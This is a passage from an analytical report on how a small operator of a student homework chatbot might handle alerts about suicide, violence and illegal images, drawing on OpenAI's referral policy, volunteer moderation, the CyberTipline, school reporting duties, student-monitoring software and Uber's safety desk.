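The Florida officers saw only the man's side of the conversation. Missing replies have also caused a dispute in Brazil, where police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. An owner who reports the threat from the boy using their chatbot should include the chatbot's replies before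 and after it, because they might show that he was writing a story or that the chatbot had encouraged him.

### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI's stated policy has changed substantially since August 2025. Back then, a small team trained on its usage policies reviewed threats against others, and OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

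Three weeks later, OpenAI announced a different rule for teenagers. Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. OpenAI promised in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) to share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager.

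The next change concerned violence. Soon after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had brought in outside experts some months earlier and made its criteria for reporting accounts more flexible. Under these, it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact and better detection of banned users who open new accounts.

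By April 2026, OpenAI had changed its wording from "may refer" to "we notify", but still only for people who might harm others. For suicidal adults, it described crisis resources and a planned trusted-contact feature, and didn't mention calling the police. In August, Huxiu wrote that the company still reported threats against others but not self-harm. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* explains that the company now also notifies parents if it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats.

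The risks of police visits, described earlier, are a good reason to treat suicide differently. But the policy leaves a gap for an adult like Maya Torres if she hasn't named a trusted contact in ChatGPT. An owner who phones the emergency services for her does more than OpenAI has said it would.

*Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (ABC News, 2026) reports that 21 prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December. They objected that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who plan to hurt others. They also asked for human review of high-risk conversations about firearms, with serious threats going to the police or to mental-health crisis teams. Anthropic has been less open about its practice. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company made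 two police referrals within six weeks and published no threshold for either.

The police also contact the companies. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, about one a week. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) applies much the same good-faith test to these requests as the Stored Communications Act does.

### Whether referrals help

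OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. As evidence, it linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no number of arrests, no breakdown by country and no earlier figure for comparison. It also didn't say how many referrals turned out to be mistaken. A company can find two good examples among 200 referrals even if most of the others achieved nothing. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 but hasn't committed to including outcomes.

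Facebook released a similar figure in 2018. In about a year of using software to look for suicidal posts, it had helped emergency workers reach some 3,500 people. The figure counts visits, so it doesn't show how many of those people were in danger or whether they were better off afterwards.

So the platforms have not shown that their referrals save lives, even though they have far more data than anyone else. Some referrals may well save lives. For the owner of the study companion, the research on crisis-line dispatches described earlier is still a better, though imperfect, guide to what happens after a call.

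### How Wikipedia's volunteers pass on a threat

Wikipedia's editors are more like the study companion's owner than OpenAI's reviewers are. Most editors are volunteers with no training in handling threats, and one might come across a suicide note while correcting an unrelated article. Under Wikipedia's guideline on responding to threats of harm, editors should report every threat, even if it seems empty, and leave the evaluation to staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site.

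A Wikipedia volunteer who sees a threat can report it in one email. According to Wikipedia's SOS page, the email should give the exact page, the time the volunteer saw the threat and their time zone. Wikimedia Foundation staff monitor the inbox around the clock and usually acknowledge the email at once, so the volunteer knows that a person has taken over.

Wikimedia's *Threats of harm* advises more experienced volunteers, who have extra powers, to alert their fellow volunteers even if they found the threat themselves, because somebody else may be able to help more effectively. Since threats often contain personal information, these volunteers should also remove them from the page's public history. They should consider blocking anyone who threatens violence, but use discretion about blocking someone who is suicidal. It makes sense for a chatbot operator to make the same distinction between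 users who threaten violence and users who are suicidal.

A design for a reporting form on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's task tracker, makes the first step even simpler. The user chooses whether to report unacceptable behaviour or an immediate threat of physical harm. For a threat, the user then selects physical harm, self-harm or public harm from a short menu, and the form sends the report privately to the emergency team.

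Wikimedia's instructions don't include figures on what happens to the people volunteers report. The arrangement is still sensible for untrained volunteers, because they report what they saw and where they saw it without having to judge whether the writer meant what they wrote.

### Volunteers on Reddit, Discord and small servers

Reddit, a site of discussion forums, also depends on volunteer moderators. Any user can report a post as a sign of suicide or self-harm, and Reddit then sends the writer a private message with crisis resources. This spares users from having to start an awkward conversation, but some people have used the feature to taunt strangers they disagree with. An operator who adds a report button should expect some malicious reports.

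On Discord, a chat platform, the people who run a group can remove a member from it, but only the company's staff can ban that person from all of Discord or look up the account's details. A volunteer moderator who sees a threat can report it to the company or the police but can't tell them where the writer lives.

Volunteers often find this kind of work draining. A 2022 survey by Angela Schöpke-Gonzalez and her colleagues found that the distress of people who had moderated Facebook groups and Reddit forums came partly from having too little time and partly from conflict with other moderators. The study companion's owner works alone and so avoids that conflict, but has even less time and nobody to take over after a difficult night.

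A moderator's presence can do some good. In 2021, David Wadden and his colleagues compared about 7,000 moderated and unmoderated group chats about mental health. Participants' outlook improved more in the moderated chats, and they behaved much better towards one another. The researchers measured this from the language people used, so their results don't show whether moderation prevents suicide attempts. The moderators were also present during the chats, whereas the study companion's owner reads the conversation the next morning.

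The closest match to a small chatbot operator is probably the administrator of a server on Mastodon, a social network of thousands of independent servers that exchange posts. The administrator pays the bills, writes the rules, handles reports and can see users' email addresses. Unlike a Wikipedia volunteer, who can hand a threat to the Wikimedia Foundation, a Mastodon administrator has no emergency team to email. In a 2023 study of Pleroma, software for similar servers, Ishaku Hassan Anaobi and colleagues found evidence that administrators of the larger servers struggled to find enough resources for moderation.

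Small servers can also miss illegal images entirely. In the same year, David Thiel and Renée DiResta of Stanford University collected about 325,000 public posts from 25 of the largest Mastodon servers over two days and found 112 matches with known CSAM. Most servers lacked the image-matching tools that large platforms use, so an administrator could host illegal images and never receive an alert.

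These studies describe conditions familiar to small chatbot operators: one person with full control of the accounts, weak detection tools and no specialist to ask. Neither study examined how administrators respond to suicidal users.

### Reports that investigators can't use

Each referral adds to the recipient's queue of cases. The best evidence about these queues concerns the CyberTipline, the system through which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives the reports of child sexual abuse material that US law requires. Pfefferkorn explains in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that NCMEC tries to locate the user, and may also try to locate the victim, before sending the report to the appropriate police force.

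That 2024 study by the Stanford Internet Observatory drew on interviews with 66 people, including police officers, NCMEC staff and platform employees. Newser's *Child Sex Abuse Tip Line May Soon Be Flooded by AI* reports that NCMEC and the police could act on almost half of the previous year's tips. The rest contained too little information, concerned images already reported many times, or were false alarms. As one fairly easy fix, the researchers proposed that platforms label their reports better.

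Police have limited time to investigate reports with little detail. NCMEC classes the weakest ones as "informational", and Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* notes that some police agencies have chosen not to receive those. An operator could therefore meet its legal duty by filing a vague report that no officer reads.

*Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes several improvements made within months of the study. One was the REPORT Act, which clarified the liability of cloud companies that provide services to NCMEC, according to AOC Safe Environment's *The CyberTipline*. The Act also made it mandatory to report child sex trafficking. Those reports rose by 323% in 2025, and NCMEC credits the new duty with exposing more of the crime.

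AI companies now also send many reports that investigators can't act on. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which more than 1.5 million had some connection with generative AI. NCMEC's *The work never stops* attributes 1.1 million of those to Amazon AI Services and says they contained no actionable information. According to The Washington Times (2026), NCMEC told a US senator that none of them included a location or a suspect. Other companies sent investigators innocuous pictures, or flagged real abuse without identifying who was involved.

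OpenAI filed 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, though we can't tell from the total how many the police could use. The study companion's owner might file one in several years, so they can spend an hour on it. A useful report includes the user's email and IP address, the time and time zone of the upload, and the surrounding messages. It should also state whether anyone opened the file. Leaving that out can delay an investigation, because in 2021 a federal appeals court held that the police had needed a warrant to open images that nobody at Google had looked at.

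### What a small operator can copy

Wikipedia's volunteers can report every threat because a staffed team sorts the reports. If the owner of the study companion forwarded all 227 weekly alerts from the earlier example to the police, the police would have the same trouble NCMEC had with Amazon's reports. The owner has to sort the alerts before passing any on.

Students, parents and teachers need one easy-to-find address for safety reports, a simple first step still worth copying from online platforms. An automatic reply can give crisis numbers and an honest estimate of when a person will read the message. The owner also needs a contact that is always available, such as 988 or the police.

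Whoever opens an alert should have few decisions to make. They can sort it into one of four types (the user is in danger, someone else is in danger, there may be an illegal image, or something else is wrong) and then follow the written instructions for that type. A friend covering the inbox for a weekend could do this without having to judge whether a user is joking.

A small operator will find it much harder to gain a large platform's experience. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 200 referrals a quarter would be one for every four million users. At the same rate, the study companion, with its 20,000 users, would report someone for a threat of violence about once in 50 years. The true rate could be higher, since its users are younger and OpenAI may miss some threats. Even so, most owners will have no experience to draw on when they first make such a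 call. It would help to practise on an invented case, with a friend playing the dispatcher.

The owner also has nobody to ask for a second opinion and much less history to review. Keeping every chat for years would provide that history but seriously harm students' privacy. A reasonable compromise is to link alerts from the same student during the 30 days the owner keeps them. A student who opens a new account with another email address will still appear to be a new user, which is how OpenAI missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. When the owner calls the police about the boy, they should say how far back their records go, so that nobody assumes there were no earlier warning signs.

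## What schools show about alerts and reporting by non-specialists

Teachers, like the owner of the study companion, rarely have training in investigating abuse or assessing suicide risk. But for decades American law has required them to report suspected child abuse, and agencies publish data on the outcomes of those reports. More recently, many schools have bought software that scans what students type and alerts staff. These alerts are closer to the owner's situation, but researchers know much less about their results.

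### What the law asks of teachers

A teacher's duty to report begins with a suspicion. According to the Children's Bureau's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2025), a federal summary of state laws as of May 2023, mandated reporters must typically report when their work gives them reason to believe that a child has been abused or neglected. They have to pass on the facts behind their suspicion but don't have to prove that it is correct. In Connecticut, the threshold is "reasonable cause to suspect or believe", and reports go to the state's child-welfare department or the police (Connecticut General Assembly, 2020).

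States differ over who must make the report. In some, such as Georgia, a teacher tells the head, who must then report. In others, including California and New York, the teacher reports to the agency and then tells the school. Seventeen states make clear that a school's own policy never relieves the teacher of the duty, and 12 forbid employers to prevent or discourage a report. Without such rules, a busy or reluctant head might not pass on a teacher's concern. A similar risk arises when a friend covers a chatbot owner's inbox, because each may assume that the other has made the report.

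Teachers who report in good faith have immunity, as described earlier, and the law in 44 states also specifically keeps the reporter's name from the person accused. In most states, a teacher who knowingly ignores a suspicion commits a crime.

Anyone else may report by the same standard, so the owner of the study companion can call a child-abuse hotline even where no law requires it. But Texas and Arkansas have banned anonymous reports, so an owner who calls about a child in either state should expect to give their own name.

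### What becomes of the reports

School staff made 21.1% of the reports that American child-welfare agencies accepted in 2023, and police and other legal personnel made 21.4%, according to Better Care Network's *Child Maltreatment 2023*. Teachers' reports seem to depend on seeing children in person. The Virginia Department of Social Services' *CPS Fact Sheet SFY2024* shows that educators' share in that state was only 14.8% in the year to mid-2021, when many children were learning at home, and rose to 24.3% the next year. The owner of a homework app doesn't see children in person, so can't notice signs such as a bruise or an empty lunchbox.

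Most reports, whoever makes them, don't end with a finding of abuse. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the federal data, agencies received about 4.37 million referrals in the 2024 fiscal year and accepted 47.1% of them. They found 15.8% of the children in the accepted cases to be victims and recorded 56.2% as unsubstantiated. Most of the rest either received an assessment with no finding either way or weren't the subject of an allegation but lived with a child who was. Overall, agencies confirmed about 12 victims for every 100 referrals.

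Teachers' reports probably lead to a finding less often than reports from the police. The two groups made nearly equal numbers of accepted reports in 2022, but those from police and legal staff produced more than 2.5 times as many confirmed types of maltreatment as those from any other source, according to CWLA's *Child Maltreatment Report 2022*. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2022* suggests that agencies may also reject more of teachers' reports. Teachers don't necessarily have poor judgement, since they may have only a child's remark to go on, while police often arrive after something has happened.

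People who study these figures disagree about what they mean. AFT (2025), an article published by an American teachers' union, argues that reporting is not an effective intervention and that schools should offer support instead. It says mandatory reporting helped turn child protection from a source of help into a system for investigating families. On this view, most unsubstantiated reports needlessly intrude on a family.

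Defenders of the system reply that legislators set the threshold low on purpose, so that trained investigators, rather than teachers, would judge each case. "Unsubstantiated" means only that the agency didn't find enough evidence, which can happen because small children can't always describe what happened and adults may lie. Child Welfare Monitor, which favours stronger intervention, cites research in which a hotline report predicted later reports and a child's development almost as well as a substantiated report did. The standard of proof also varies between states. Maine confirms more than ten times as many victims per child as New Jersey, but its children are unlikely to suffer ten times as much abuse.

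Evidence from Western Australia partly supports both readings. The state began requiring teachers, doctors, nurses and police to report suspected child sexual abuse in 2009. Ben Mathews and colleagues found that reports from these groups rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, while confirmed cases roughly doubled, from 160 to 327. The share of reports that investigators confirmed fell from 24% to 13%. There were about 11 additional reports for each additional confirmed case. Whether that was worth it depends on how an investigation affects the families in the other ten, which these figures don't measure.

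There is less support for extending the duty to report to everybody. In 2017 Grace Ho and colleagues compared American states and did not find that those with a universal duty identified more physically abused children. Extra reports can also delay other people's reports. Pennsylvania widened its reporting laws after a university football coach there was convicted of abusing boys, and the state's auditor general later reported that the child-abuse hotline had left about 42,000 calls unanswered in 2015.

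A low threshold makes sense for child-abuse hotlines because staff screen the calls, and more than half of referrals never reach an investigator. But a 911 call about a suicidal student may bring officers to her door within minutes. The owner of the study companion can therefore call a child-abuse hotline on weaker evidence than they would need to call 911.

### Why teachers stay silent, and what training changes

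Teachers also fail to report cases they should. When Maureen Kenny surveyed 197 American teachers in 2001, their reasons for not reporting included fear of making an inaccurate report, a lack of physical signs, and doubt that child-protection services would help. An owner who has only a few lines of text is likely to have the same three reasons for not reporting.

Wanting to help isn't enough if people don't know how to report a concern. *Teachers and Caregivers Knowledge and Attitude About Child Rights and Child Protection* surveyed 565 people in Oman. Most had a positive attitude towards protecting children but knew little about the available services or how to report a case. A chatbot owner could fix this lack of knowledge in an afternoon by looking up the hotlines for the places where most students live.

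Training can considerably improve knowledge of the duty to report abuse. The trial in *Educating early childhood care and education providers to improve knowledge and attitudes* randomly assigned American childcare workers to take an online course on reporting abuse or to wait for it. A 2022 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical and social research, put the gain in knowledge at about 1.1 standard deviations. That would lift an average participant above roughly 86% of those who hadn't taken the course. Attitudes improved less, by about 0.6 standard deviations.

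Cochrane's reviewers found 11 trials of training, with about 1,500 participants, but couldn't tell whether trained people report more real cases or make fewer mistaken reports. Knowing the rules may not be enough to overcome a fear of being wrong. Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise* suggests that agencies are rejecting more referrals partly because reporters need training on when a family needs other kinds of support. If so, good training might reduce the number of reports.

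A course is still a cheap way for the owner of the study companion to learn what to tell a hotline. Most states' child-welfare agencies offer training materials on their websites. But the courses teach people to notice signs in children they meet in person, and none of these trials tested people who read chat logs.

### Software that reads students' work

About 1,500 American school districts use software from a company called Gaggle to monitor about six million students. Bryan and Lurye (2025) explain in *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* that an algorithm scans what students write and search for on school laptops and accounts at any hour. When it finds possible signs of suicide, violence or bullying, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. They alert the school if the problem may be serious, and phone a staff member if the danger seems imminent.

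Not every company has a person check the alerts first. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) studied the websites of 14 companies that sell such software and found human review teams at only six. They counted Gaggle among those without one, which contradicts Bryan and Lurye's account. A school that relied on a vendor's website might not learn who reads its students' messages.

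The number of alerts varies greatly between districts. In the table, the figures for Lawrence and Polk County come from *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation (Lurye, 2025). The figures for Vancouver come from Bryan and Lurye. Those for New Franklin, which uses a free product called Bark, come from The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*.

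| District | Alerts | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | Over 1,200 incidents in ten months | Staff judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Vancouver, Washington | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students in a year, 10% of enrolment | The district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases one counsellor handled |
| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 in four years | 72 involuntary hospitalizations |
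| New Franklin, Missouri | Hundreds of thousands since 2022, with about 400 students | Staff identified "some" students who may have considered self-harm |

In Lawrence, homework alone caused over 200 false alarms. One student triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The school called in students from a photography class because Gaggle had wrongly detected nudity in their photos and deleted the photos. The district later adjusted the settings. The study companion deals almost entirely with homework, so its owner should expect the same problem and test the filter on ordinary essays before relying on it.

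More than a third of Lawrence's alerts concerned something real, compared with 12% in the earlier example of a filter for suicidal intent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because staff in Lawrence could count bullying or a violent threat as a real issue, and Gaggle's reviewers may already have removed many of the false alarms. The staff's judgements could also be wrong, since nobody tracked the students afterwards to check.

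School staff then have to handle the alerts, which can take much of their time. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) summarizes a New York Times investigation in which the head of counselling in a Missouri district said alerts took up about a quarter of his working hours and a third of other counsellors' time. One administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts triggered by students researching suicide for a class. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, an ethics researcher at the American research institute RAND, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts don't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors to respond.

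Some alerts have clearly led to help. Soon after the school district in Neosho, Missouri, began trying out GoGuardian Beacon, a rival product, counsellor Tracy Clements learned that a student had searched for a lethal dose of a medicine. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the student's home and found pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. In a district near Seattle, a child who staff thought might be a trafficking victim used Gaggle to communicate with them, knowing they would read the messages.

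### Arrests, hospitals and exposed secrets

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates on a school account. They teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. The monitoring software Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to a lawsuit by her parents, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest and 20 days at an alternative school.

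Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the product, which he intended for intervening before a problem reached the police. The owner of the study companion would be right to treat a message like the girl's as urgent, because it named a target and a day. But only her earlier messages showed that she was joking, so the owner should read the earlier messages before calling anyone. This takes a minute or two, even in an emergency.

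The figures from Polk County are harder to interpret. About one alert in seven led to an involuntary hospitalization under Florida's Baker Act, which lets the authorities hold someone for a mental-health examination if they appear to be a danger to themselves or others. The software may have found 72 children in grave danger, or staff may have sent children to hospital who needed to talk to a counsellor. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember such examinations as traumatic. The district did not comment to the Associated Press, and the published figures don't show how the children were afterwards.

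Alerts can expose students' private writing even when nobody has misjudged a student, as happened in Vancouver. Reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the district what kinds of writing set off alerts. Staff sent them links to Gaggle's screenshots without realising that anyone with a link could open them. The reporters gained access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents, in which students wrote about depression, abuse, eating disorders and suicide. The documents may also have revealed to school officials that at least six students were gay or transgender or were questioning their gender.

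The links worked without a password because staff often received alerts on their phones late at night and needed to open them quickly. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but anyone who has a newer link can still open it. A small operator can avoid this compromise by sending an email that says only "New urgent alert" and links to a page that the owner's phone is already logged in to. If the email is forwarded, it doesn't reveal what the alert contains.

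Students also change what they write. A Vancouver counsellor said students find workarounds once they know the software is flagging them. In Owasso, Oklahoma, one girl stopped looking up anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health without knowing the school was testing Gaggle, which then alerted officials to what a student had disclosed. Most of Durham's staff had found the software helpful, but the school board stopped using it in 2023 after hearing that an alert had also outed a student to an unsupportive family.

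Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025 over what they call illegal searches. *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2025) reports their allegation that Gaggle often seized messages about mental health before they could reach the teacher, counsellor or parent the student was writing to. If that is true, the software blocked the contact it was meant to bring about. A chatbot filter that deletes a distressed message instead of answering it would do the same.

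The district has since switched to another company, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change. In *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, Schneider (2026) reports that a judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for delaying their requests for public records. A jury trial on the monitoring itself is due in January 2027.

### Does monitoring prevent suicides?

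The most favourable evidence comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. It compares youth suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 in 65 American counties where schools used Beacon continuously with rates in 1,236 control counties. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that measures how much the gap between two groups changes over time. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained after adjusting for region and population.

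This result would be important if Beacon caused it, but the method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path without the software. That is risky for these years because the pandemic affected counties very differently. Districts that bought Beacon and kept it may also have hired counsellors or started other prevention programmes at the same time. The researchers also chose counties with sustained use, which left out places where schools tried Beacon and gave it up.

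Suicide is also rare enough that county rates vary a lot by chance. About 11 in every 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 24 died by suicide in 2021, so a county with 20,000 people of that age would expect about two deaths a year. Pooling 65 counties reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. A stronger study would compare schools instead of counties and check whether the students who received help were the ones Beacon had flagged.

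The study supports only limited causal inferences, according to its abstract. GoGuardian (2025) repeats that caution but tells potential customers that the findings "strongly suggest" a meaningful role for such tools. Its announcement also uses "we" when describing the analysis. The company may have copied the researchers' wording, but a school should find out who paid for the study and who took part before relying on it.

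GoGuardian also credits Beacon with a drop in student suicides in Neosho, where the district averaged two a year before adopting the software and then had none for four years. If the underlying rate had stayed at two a year, the chance of four years without a death would be about 1 in 3,000. But districts often buy such software after an unusually bad period, when suicides are likely to fall anyway, and a company with thousands of customers can choose its best example. Clements attributes part of the drop to earlier work that taught students coping skills and where to find help.

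*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) studied 227 young people and linked severe self-harm alerts to cyberbullying and other online risks. But it used the alerts as its measure of suicidal behaviour, so it couldn't test whether the alerts were right or whether anyone benefited from them.

RAND researchers interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others for a 2023 report. In February 2024, they wrote in Time that no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they had been at risk. They also wrote that nobody had documented how schools and police responded or whether the students got care. In January 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics concluded that there wasn't enough data to judge how well the software identifies students at risk. In July 2025, O'Daffer and colleagues still found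 little research on whether it works.

Schools have used these alerts for years without learning much from them, mainly because they don't record what happens after each one. The owner of the study companion could do slightly better by adding the outcome, when they can find it out, to their note on each alert. One small app won't produce enough cases to prove anything about suicide, but after a few months the owner would know which kinds of message cause most of the false alarms.

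### Nights, weekends and holidays

Twelve of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied monitor students around the clock, but school counsellors go home in the afternoon. In a trial before Beacon's launch, 20% of the alerts that needed action came outside school hours, according to GoGuardian (2019). The study companion's share is probably higher, because students do homework after school and the app isn't confined to school laptops.

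Ten of the 14 companies send these alerts to staff whom the school has named in advance, and ten have employees on call to support those staff. Gaggle phones its school contacts about imminent danger and may ask the police for a welfare check if nobody answers. O'Daffer and colleagues found only one other company, Netsweeper, that said it might contact the police itself.

RAND researchers found that many schools automatically send alerts about suicide risk to the local police at weekends and on holidays, bypassing school staff. This gets someone to the student quickly, but it removes the counsellor who might have recognised a mistake. Officers who have probably never met the student must then judge an ambiguous sentence.

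In one case from the New York Times investigation, police woke a 16-year-old girl and her family at night after the software flagged a poem she had written years before. She was in no danger, but the visit shook her. Her father complained that armed officers had come instead of a social worker. A school counsellor told the girl's mother that she had felt she had to call the police, because she couldn't have forgiven herself if the girl had come to harm. The owner of the study companion may feel the same pressure at 2 a.m., so it would help to have decided beforehand what sort of message justifies a call.

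Vendors prefer to describe cases in which their systems worked. Lightspeed Systems' *Suicide Risk Identified Through Online Activity in Top 50 School District* describes a student who typed late at night that she felt hopeless and wanted to die, then searched for methods. A company employee on the night shift read the alert within minutes and contacted the district's safety team and school police. This response depended on a person who was awake, a recent and explicit message, and a district that knew where the student lived, whereas the owner of the study companion may have only the message.

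Alongside, a school wellness chatbot, checks with the student before alerting anyone else. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* explains that when the software detects a possible risk, the chatbot asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If she says yes, it asks what is happening and how serious it is, directs her to a crisis line such as 988 and helps her write a safety plan. Meanwhile, it emails and texts school staff. If she says no, one of the company's clinicians reviews the chat within 24 hours.

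This procedure suits a small operator better than an automatic call to the police because it gives the student help at once and gathers some of the context that a filter lacks. It works less well when a student denies a real danger, as many suicidal people do. That student may wait a day for a clinician, and the study companion's owner has no clinician at all. So the chatbot should still show the crisis line to a student who denies being in danger, and the owner should read that student's conversation first in the morning.

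### What a school has and an operator lacks

School staff can weigh an alert against what they know about the student. Staff in New Franklin do this, and move some students up the list because of earlier concerns. Stateline's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* (2024) describes an elementary-school counsellor in Delaware who got a call because a pupil had searched "how to die", though the pupil turned out not to want to die. A counsellor can find that out by talking to the child at school. A counsellor in Vancouver pointed out that even a false alarm may be useful, because it lets her meet a student she didn't know.

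The owner of the study companion has no such history and no counsellor, and often doesn't know the user's name. If a third of the alerts in Lawrence were worth acting on, that was partly because someone there could act on them. The same alerts would be less useful to a stranger, so the good outcomes in Neosho and elsewhere are a poor guide to what the owner could achieve.

A school can also do more harm because it knows the child. A teacher told the RAND researchers about a student with a mental-health problem whom the school suspended instead of sending to a counsellor. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, 55% of LGBTQ+ students said that they or someone they knew had got into trouble because of flagged activity, compared with 41% of other students. These figures overstate how many students got into trouble, because the question included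 people the students knew. A student might reasonably tell a homework chatbot something because the chatbot, unlike a school, can't suspend her.

If a student has mentioned her school and seems to be in danger during the school day, a counsellor there may still be the best person to reach her. A public school district probably counts as a governmental entity under the Stored Communications Act, so the owner could tell the district what she wrote if her life were in immediate danger. In less urgent cases the chatbot can ask whether there is an adult at school she trusts, and help her write to them.

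## What gig platforms and other front-line businesses show

Uber drivers, food couriers and Airbnb hosts often work alone and with little training in handling danger, and like the owner of the study companion, they mostly deal with strangers. But the company behind the app has a central safety desk, which the owner lacks. When a driver reports an incident, the desk's staff investigate it, decide what happens to the accounts involved and deal with the police.

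Victims may sue the company that runs the desk, so the people who decide how serious a report is work for an employer with an interest in its being minor. Banks and hair salons have instead tried giving ordinary staff a short course in noticing danger.

### From the emergency button to the safety desk

A driver or passenger in immediate danger can call 911 from inside Uber's app without waiting for customer support, which checks in afterwards. The screen shows the car's location, make, model and number plate, so the caller doesn't need to know the address. According to Uber, dispatchers in more than 250 American cities and counties can also receive these details digitally.

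Uber also looks for trouble that nobody has reported, such as a long unexplained stop. *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a case from Houston in December 2023. An intoxicated woman got into an Uber at 8:53 p.m. for a 22-minute ride. The car left its route and stopped twice. Uber's system sent her two notifications and an automated phone call, but she answered none of them. The driver marked the trip complete at 2:01 a.m., and at 5:50 a.m. the woman phoned Uber to report that he had raped her. Uber barred him. He already had two complaints for inappropriate comments, and Uber asked in an internal report whether its "actions (or lack of actions)" were defensible.

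The software had detected a problem, but when a message went unanswered, it only sent another or did nothing. A chatbot that asks a student whether she is safe will sometimes get no answer either. Most students who stop replying have probably gone to bed, so the owner can't call the police every time. But the owner can decide beforehand to treat silence as urgent after a stated plan and to wait until morning after a vague remark.

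Most reports arrive after the ride. Uber and Lyft sort reports of sexual misconduct into 21 categories, from staring to rape, using a scheme developed with the anti-violence organization RALIANCE. According to Uber's second safety report, the category helps determine which Uber agents receive the case and what they do next.

When a passenger reports that her Uber driver kissed her against her will, a team of investigators handles the case, Steel explains in *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road*. An agent suspends the driver's access to the app, tries to speak to both people, and collects GPS data and any recordings. Uber says it bars the driver if the passenger gives a statement or other evidence supports the report.

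If the passenger instead reports that the driver flirted or stared, usually no employee investigates. Software logs the complaint and sends the driver a warning and training material. Complaints can also add "notations" to the driver's record, and severe or well-supported complaints add more. Uber bars drivers after three notations.

In August 2022 a woman in Florida complained that her driver had asked to follow her on Instagram and then seemed to wait nearby to get her return trip. Uber classified this as flirting and emailed him educational videos with the words "NO RESPONSE REQUIRED". The next week another passenger accused him of rape. He said the sex was consensual. The Instagram request sounds like flirting, but the waiting sounds more like stalking, and an agent who phoned the first woman might have seen the difference.

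### Whether the desk calls the police

In 2019 The Washington Post reported that Uber forbade its American investigators to pass allegations to the police, even after a confession to a serious crime. Uber also barred them from advising victims to make their own police reports or find a lawyer. A former investigator said the team's first job was to protect Uber. The company replied that victims should decide whether to involve the police, and that it had begun offering to contact the police for them, according to *Uber stopped its own investigators from reporting crimes to the police*.

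Uber has a point about choice, because some victims don't want the police involved. But respecting a victim's choice doesn't justify a ban on suggesting that she go to the police herself.

In 2017 a Metropolitan Police officer complained that Uber had failed to report nine offences, six of them sexual assaults, according to Fortune (2017). Transport for London, which licenses the city's taxis and minicabs, refused to renew Uber's licence that September. While appealing, Uber began reporting serious incidents to the police itself.

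Jones (2018), a director of Uber's London company, gave the early results in *Second Witness Statement of Fred Jones*. By 12 April 2018, Uber had reported 231 incidents. Only about a quarter of the passengers agreed to let Uber include their details. Uber reported the other incidents without those details, and the police asked for more information in about half of those cases. So the police received the passenger's details in roughly 60% of all cases and didn't ask for them in the remaining 90 or so cases.

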